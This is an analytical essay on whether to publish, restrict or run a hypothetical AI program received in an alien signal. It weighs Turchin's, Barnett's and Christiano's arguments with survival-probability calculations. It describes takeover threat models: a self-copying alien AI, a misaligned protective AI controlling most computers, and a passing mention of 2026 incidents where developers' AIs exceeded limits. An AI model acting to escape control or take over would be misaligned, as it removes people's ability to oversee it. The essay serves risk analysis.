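| Detected content | Goes in the public report | Goes in a peer-reviewed report | No full publication |
| Storage | Permanent, and available to scientists | At least two locations, and accessible to scientists | No computer with an internet connection |
| Replies | None without the guidance and consent of a body such as the United Nations | None before the outcome of international consultations | No change |
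| Running received code | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |

The 2026 revision covers more of the data, so it moved slightly further from Turchin's position. Like the 2010 version, it also calls for international agreement to protect the signal's frequency from interference, which jamming would cause. Barnett had hoped that a careful academic paper on dangerous messages might persuade the SETI community to add a safeguard, but the revised rules don't include one.

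Neither version has legal force. The 2010 Declaration at least had signatories, who promised not to reply without international consent. Garrett and colleagues dropped the signatories and treat the new principles as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field. This may spread the principles more widely, but it means no particular observatory has signed up to them.

Garrett told Cooper in January 2026 that the draft didn't explicitly address the risk of a harmful download, although its instructions on storing data would reduce that risk indirectly. The adopted text has the same instructions. Careful storage might well prevent somebody from running a program by accident, but it would do little to prevent deliberate use, since astronomers are supposed to make the data accessible to other scientists.

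The ban on replies concerns messages that people choose to send. Someone who ran the program to see what it did could honestly say they hadn't replied to anyone, even though a self-copying AI would eventually transmit something.

*SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) quotes Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, who expects governments to take these questions seriously only after a confirmed detection. He says the United Nations has so far refused to make them a priority. Waiting is reasonable for a decision about replies, which people can postpone for as long as they like. A decision about received programs is more urgent, because astronomers following the Declaration would have published the data before a worldwide assembly had met.

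The Academy could still add a rule against running received programs. *A New Version of the SETI Protocols* (Denning, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) was due to present the Declaration at a congress in Türkiye on 6 October 2026, and the Academy plans to supplement the Declaration with best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct. The guidelines could include the rule, although they would have no more legal force than the Declaration. The Academy also plans a committee, with experts in law and ethics, to give advice after a detection.

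### Is it safer to share the message or restrict it?

Openness makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the message. Cooper thinks the greatest risk in SETI may be that people fight over the information or hoard it, and that the best outcome would be for observatories around the world to collect it together. Civilian astronomers have a reason to work with other observatories because they need outside confirmation. Cooper warns that a military team that made the discovery might be less willing to talk.

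Openness also lets people check each other's work. If one team announced that the message contained a cure for cancer, others could read the same passage and find that it didn't. Somebody might also notice that the program was designed to transmit copies of itself, and warn everybody in time. A small secret group would be more likely to miss this.

The case for restriction is that fewer people could run the program. Each additional group with a copy could be reckless or make an honest mistake, and checking a translation takes longer than starting a program.

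The two cases conflict over only part of a message. Astronomers could publish the pictures and the lessons in arithmetic, which people need to check a translation, without giving anybody an AI. The cases conflict over the program itself and the location of the signal, because anyone with the location and a good enough dish can record the program. Independent astronomers need that same location to confirm the detection. If the signal is strong and repeats, it is therefore almost impossible to confirm it openly while restricting the program.

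Restriction would also have to begin before anyone knew it was necessary. If the data spread before people understand them, as Garrett expects, a rule restricting only dangerous messages would take effect too late. A rule restricting every detection would avoid this, but it would also restrict harmless signals, which may be nearly all of them.

A rule against running received programs avoids this dilemma, because people can publish a program without running it. The rule would do less to stop a determined group than successful secrecy would. But secrecy about a strong, repeating signal would probably fail, and governments that discovered the attempt would trust each other even less. For that kind of signal, open data and a clear rule against running the program looks better. If only a few large observatories could receive the signal, a delay for review would have a much better chance of working.

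### Should people wait until they have their own AI?

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity has its own powerful AI, which could work like antivirus software against an alien one. He would also support resuming SETI once humanity understood AI better. In 2018 he expected the delay to last only a few decades.

Alexander Panov told Turchin that a postponement wouldn't work, and that a single controlled international programme would be more likely to follow strict rules. Turchin concedes that a postponement is unlikely, because SETI has many enthusiastic and independent researchers, and even METI has continued despite wider agreement that it may be dangerous. He therefore proposes concentrating all SETI research in one centre instead. A single centre could supervise its staff closely, but it would be an obvious target for governments that wanted the message,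 and it couldn't prevent outsiders from listening.

If SETI stopped, other astronomers could still find a signal. Turchin expects signals from other galaxies to turn up in ordinary studies of galaxies, and several suspected beacons were found in research unrelated to aliens. A complete postponement would have to cover much of astronomy, or at least prevent astronomers from following up anything that looked artificial.

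AI has advanced quickly since 2018, which strengthens Turchin's advice to wait for a protective AI. If one is years away instead of decades, astronomers would lose less by waiting. His weaker condition has arguably been met already, since people understand far better what learning programs can do. But that understanding gives little reason to relax, because it makes a dangerous AI in a message more plausible and hasn't produced a reliable way to inspect one.

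The same progress has made it more dangerous to detect a signal before the protection is ready, because more groups could now act on it than when Turchin wrote his paper. More organisations own computers that can run a large AI, and AI tools may help people decode a message they could never have decoded alone.

A more capable AI is also not necessarily a trustworthy guard. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that developers can't yet guarantee that their own AI will stay within its limits. A protective AI would have to recognise dangerous programs and prevent everyone from running them. It could recognise them crudely, by treating any large program of alien origin as dangerous. Preventing everyone from running them would require some authority over most of the world's computers, and a misaligned AI with that authority would be a disaster even if no message ever came.

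Turchin adds that the guard might ban people from receiving alien messages, or might be defeated by an alien AI that had been developed for millions of years. Against such an AI, the guard would have the advantages of already controlling its own hardware and knowing a lot about the Earth, and the alien program would do nothing until somebody ran it.

How much a pause would achieve depends on the size of the risk. Barnett's estimate works out at 0.001% to 0.002% per decade, so a perfectly effective ten-year pause could prevent at most that much. If Turchin's estimate is cut to about 0.3% to allow for the years that have already passed, a pause lasting the rest of his period of vulnerability could prevent up to 150 to 300 times as much risk. Closing down a field of science is hard to justify on Barnett's figures. A rule against running alien programs is easier to justify on either estimate,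 because it requires almost no sacrifice unless a message arrives.

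## Could building it ever be the better choice?

Turchin thinks people might have good reason to run an alien program if humanity would probably die out without it. He imagines senders he calls "space effective altruists", after the movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. They know that most young civilisations destroy themselves, so they transmit a friendly AI to help others avoid this.

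In Turchin's example, 99% of civilisations at humanity's stage go extinct, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving on its own. The AI in the message has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of killing everyone, so running it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 50%. Turchin has in mind people who doubt that they can build a safe AI themselves and already see signs of a coming catastrophe.

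### The rule behind the example

The example implies that running the program is the better choice only if the chance that it is safe exceeds the chance of surviving without it, though Turchin doesn't state this general rule. "Safe" has to mean that the program would protect people from whatever else was about to kill them, not just that it would do no harm.

If s is the chance that the program is safe and p is the chance of surviving without it, running the program multiplies humanity's chance of survival by s/p.

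| Chance of surviving without the program | If the program is 50% likely to be safe | If 10% likely | If 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times as high | 10 times as high | No change |
| 10% | 5 times as high | No change | A tenth as high |
| 50% | No change | A fifth as high | A fiftieth as high |
| 90% | About half as high | A ninth as high | A ninetieth as high |

The program might also have no effect. Suppose it has a chance s of saving everyone and a chance h of killing everyone, and otherwise leaves their chance of survival at p. The chance of survival after running it is then s + (1 − s − h)p, which is higher than p only if s/h is greater than p/(1 − p). People with a 90% chance of surviving without the program should therefore run it only if it is more than nine times as likely to save them as to kill them. With Turchin's figure of 1%, they should run it even if it is 98 times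 as likely to kill them as to save them, so the case for running it depends heavily on that figure.

The rule also counts only survival. A program that kept everyone alive in permanent captivity would satisfy it, although many people would rather risk death than live under such a program.

### How good are the two estimates?

Turchin assumes the 50% figure without deriving it. If harmful messages greatly outnumber friendly ones, as his selection argument suggests, the true figure could be far lower. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the AIs sent in such messages were safe. Running the program would then cut even a 1% chance of survival to 0.1%, and a promise from the senders wouldn't improve those odds.

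The 1% is also an assumption. Nobody knows how many civilisations go extinct, and humanity might be luckier or more careful than most. Turchin theorises, however, that a SETI-attack works best where young civilisations usually die out, so finding one would be evidence that humanity's own prospects were poor. He concludes that the attack would be less dangerous than it seemed, since it might offer some chance of survival to people who otherwise had little.

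Suppose people start out thinking that civilisations like theirs have either a 1% or an 80% chance of surviving, and that the two are equally likely. If a SETI-attack is ten times as likely to turn up if the chance is 1%, finding one should lower their estimate of their own chances from about 40% to about 8%. But this reasoning works only if the message is a SETI-attack, and the surer people are of that, the less they should expect the program to save them. The discovery therefore lowers both numbers in the rule, and it isn't clear which would fall further.

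### Why not wait?

The example compares running the program now with never running it, but people could also wait. They might never be able to undo running a powerful AI. If they wait, they can still run it next year, because they have the recording and can make another if the signal repeats.

Suppose the program is 50% likely to be safe, and people think their chance of surviving without it is equally likely to be 1% or 61%, which averages 31%. Under the rule, they should run the program, because 50% is more than 31%. But suppose that in ten years they will know which figure is right, perhaps because they will have learned whether they can control their own AI. They can then run the program if the figure is 1%, which gives them a 50% chance, and leave it alone if the figure is 61%. Waiting gives them a 55.5% chance overall, which is better than the 50% they would get by running the program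 immediately.

If they wait, the catastrophe might come before they have decided. In this example, waiting is still better unless the chance of that happening, if their prospects are poor, is more than 22%.

In Turchin's extreme case, where people are certain that they have only a 1% chance of survival without the program, waiting would gain them very little. Even a perfect test of the program would raise their chance only from 50% to 50.5%, because if they found that it was harmful, they would be left with their original 1%. The argument for waiting is much stronger when people don't know how much danger they are in, which is humanity's actual position.

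Senders who know nothing about Earth can't tell how urgent its problems are, so people shouldn't let them set a deadline. During the delay, people might also develop a trustworthy AI of their own. Turchin would postpone SETI altogether until people have such an AI to protect them. It would also help them study the alien program, which they might then no longer need.

### Who would be most tempted?

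The rule is meant for humanity as a whole, but people may apply it to themselves. Someone dying of an incurable disease has almost no chance of surviving without help, so even a 5% chance that the program is safe might seem worth taking. A government about to lose a war might reason the same way. In both cases, everyone else would share the risk without being in the same danger.

Even people who cared about everyone could misjudge the odds. A group that believes catastrophe is near has a motive to overrate the offer, because the program may be the only hope it can see. Suppose humanity really has a 60% chance of surviving alone and the program is 20% likely to be safe. A group that puts these figures at 10% and 40% will think that building the program makes everyone's survival four times as likely, when it actually cuts the chance to a third.

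Desperate people sometimes have good reason to gamble. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, which concerns existential risk in general, compared survival to crossing a threshold. By that reasoning, people should prefer strategies whose results vary widely if they expect to fall short, and avoid them if they expect to succeed. But someone pointed out in reply that making survival more likely is good at any level of risk. So even people in serious danger should compare the alien program with ordinary ways of improving their chances, such as better research on controlling AI. If that research could raise their chance of survival from 1% to 5%, the program would be worth running only if it were more than 5% likely to be safe.

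### Might an alien AI be better than our own?

Christiano has made a different argument, which is about values and doesn't require humans to survive. Suppose humans are likely to build a misaligned AI, which will take over and pursue something nobody cares about. Christiano says an alien message could then be a "hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt). If the aliens also failed to control their AI, running it would turn out badly, but humans were heading for a bad outcome anyway. If the aliens succeeded, their AI would serve their values, and he thinks humans should be happy for it to take over the Earth.

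*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* later repeated this argument, stressing that people should normally avoid alien signals and that listening is worthwhile only if they expect to build a disastrous AI themselves.

Christiano gives two possible reasons for caring whether the aliens get what they want. The first is the veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know which of its members they would be. In Christiano's version, we don't know which civilisation we will be. We could have been the aliens who succeeded, and would then have wanted the failed civilisations to let our AI take over.

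Even selfish civilisations might agree to this before they know which of them will fail, because each can expect to gain from it. Suppose two civilisations each have a 50% chance of building an AI that serves their values, and one that fails loses its region of space to an AI that nobody wants. Without an agreement, each controls half a region on average. If they agree that when only one succeeds, it gets both regions, each has a 25% chance of controlling two regions and a 25% chance of controlling one, for an average of three-quarters of a region.

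But people deciding whether to run an alien AI would already know that they were the ones in trouble, so handing over the Earth wouldn't get them anything in return. If they were certain to fail, they would lose nothing by it, but if they had been too pessimistic, they would have given up a future of their own.

Christiano's second reason is acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate. Each party predicts what the other is likely to do, taking into account that the other is reasoning about it in the same way. The easiest case is two copies of one program in separate rooms, each of which can help the other by making a small sacrifice. Since both copies will make the same choice, a copy that helps can expect to be helped, so helping is in its own interest. Similarly, aliens might design their AI to treat humans well because they expect humans would have done the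 same for them if their positions had been reversed.

Christiano considers acausal trade relatively likely, but says it's complicated whether people should be so cooperative towards aliens. Humans and aliens are not copies of each other, and people on Earth would have little idea how the senders reasoned. There is no accepted theory of how alike two parties must be before this kind of cooperation makes sense.

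Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, remained sceptical of Christiano's argument. If he is right that astronomers should already have found a beacon from any determined sender, people will probably never face this choice. Barnett thinks that humans will probably make their own AI reasonably safe, in which case they wouldn't need a desperate gamble on an alien one.

Christiano thinks the argument matters when humanity's prospects are worse than average, but people need to compare those prospects with the average sender's, which may be quite different from the average civilisation's. Suppose half of all civilisations build an AI that serves them, but uncontrolled AIs send nine times as many messages as the successful civilisations. Only 10% of the messages would then come from civilisations that succeeded. Even someone who valued alien and human futures equally should prefer to rely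 on humanity's own AI unless it had less than a 10% chance of turning out well.

An AI that serves its makers might serve only a few of them. In *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020), Keith Cooper points out that a planet could be at peace because a dictatorship had left nobody free. If such a civilisation kept control of its AI, that would be no reason for humans to want the AI here.

Many people would also reject the idea that an alien future could make up for losing a human one. *parfit singer aliens* gives a reason to take the idea more seriously. If alien lives have moral value, discovering them would mean that humanity's future is only a tiny part of what matters. But this is a weak reason to run the program, because if the aliens are already flourishing elsewhere, their future doesn't depend on getting the Earth as well.

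### What could people gain without running anything?

Cooper thinks a message from a friendly species is at least as plausible as one containing a hostile AI, and could greatly benefit society. The best-known version of this hope is Carl Sagan's Encyclopaedia Galactica, which featured in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. The encyclopaedia would contain everything a civilisation knew, and perhaps describe the technologies and cultures of many other worlds. Garrett's alien language model is a more recent version.

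People could get many of these benefits just by reading.

| Possible benefit | Could people get it by reading alone? |
|---|---|
| Learning that another civilisation exists | Yes, and a beacon would be enough |
| A warning about a danger | Yes, if they can understand it |
| An encyclopaedia | Yes, unless they need the senders' program to decompress it |
| A design for a new technology | They could study it, but building it is a separate risk |
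| A language model that answers questions | No |
| An AI that protects humanity | No |

An encyclopaedia would be quite practical to send. One with a million articles of 5,000 characters each, at one byte per character, would take up 5 gigabytes. Transmitting it would take less than five days at the 100 kilobits a second that Carrigan assumed, or nearly 13 years at Turchin's 100 bits a second. The sender could leave it uncompressed, or compress it simply enough that the receivers could write their own software to decompress it.

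A warning could be much shorter. Turchin's example is a message warning against experiments with a certain particle, because the explosion could destroy the planet. Such a warning might save humanity without anyone running a program. Turchin acknowledges that it might also be a trick to stop people from developing a useful technology. Physicists could look for independent evidence of the danger before deciding how much research to give up. If the warning covered only one kind of experiment, obeying it would probably do far less harm than wrongly trusting an AI.

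People who only read the message would mainly miss the chance to have a conversation. In Centauri Dreams, McConnell contrasts a static message, like the pictures on the Voyager Golden Record, with one made of programs. The senders would take years to answer a question, while a program on Earth could answer immediately. If the message contained a language model, people could learn almost nothing from its parameters without running it.

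A sender who had trained a language model on its own civilisation's writing could transmit some of that writing instead of the model. People could then train a new model on it with software they had written themselves. The new model would know less if the sender transmitted only a small part of the writing, and a dishonest sender could choose texts that taught it harmful behaviour. But its developers could examine everything they had trained it on, which they couldn't do if they received only the finished model.

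In Turchin's example, the AI rescues humanity, which is the hardest benefit to get without running the program. But senders who knew how to make an AI safe for strangers could explain their method. People would have to check the explanation carefully, because following instructions they didn't understand would be much like building the alien AI. If they did understand it, they could use it to make their own AI safer, and they would still have the alien program if that failed.
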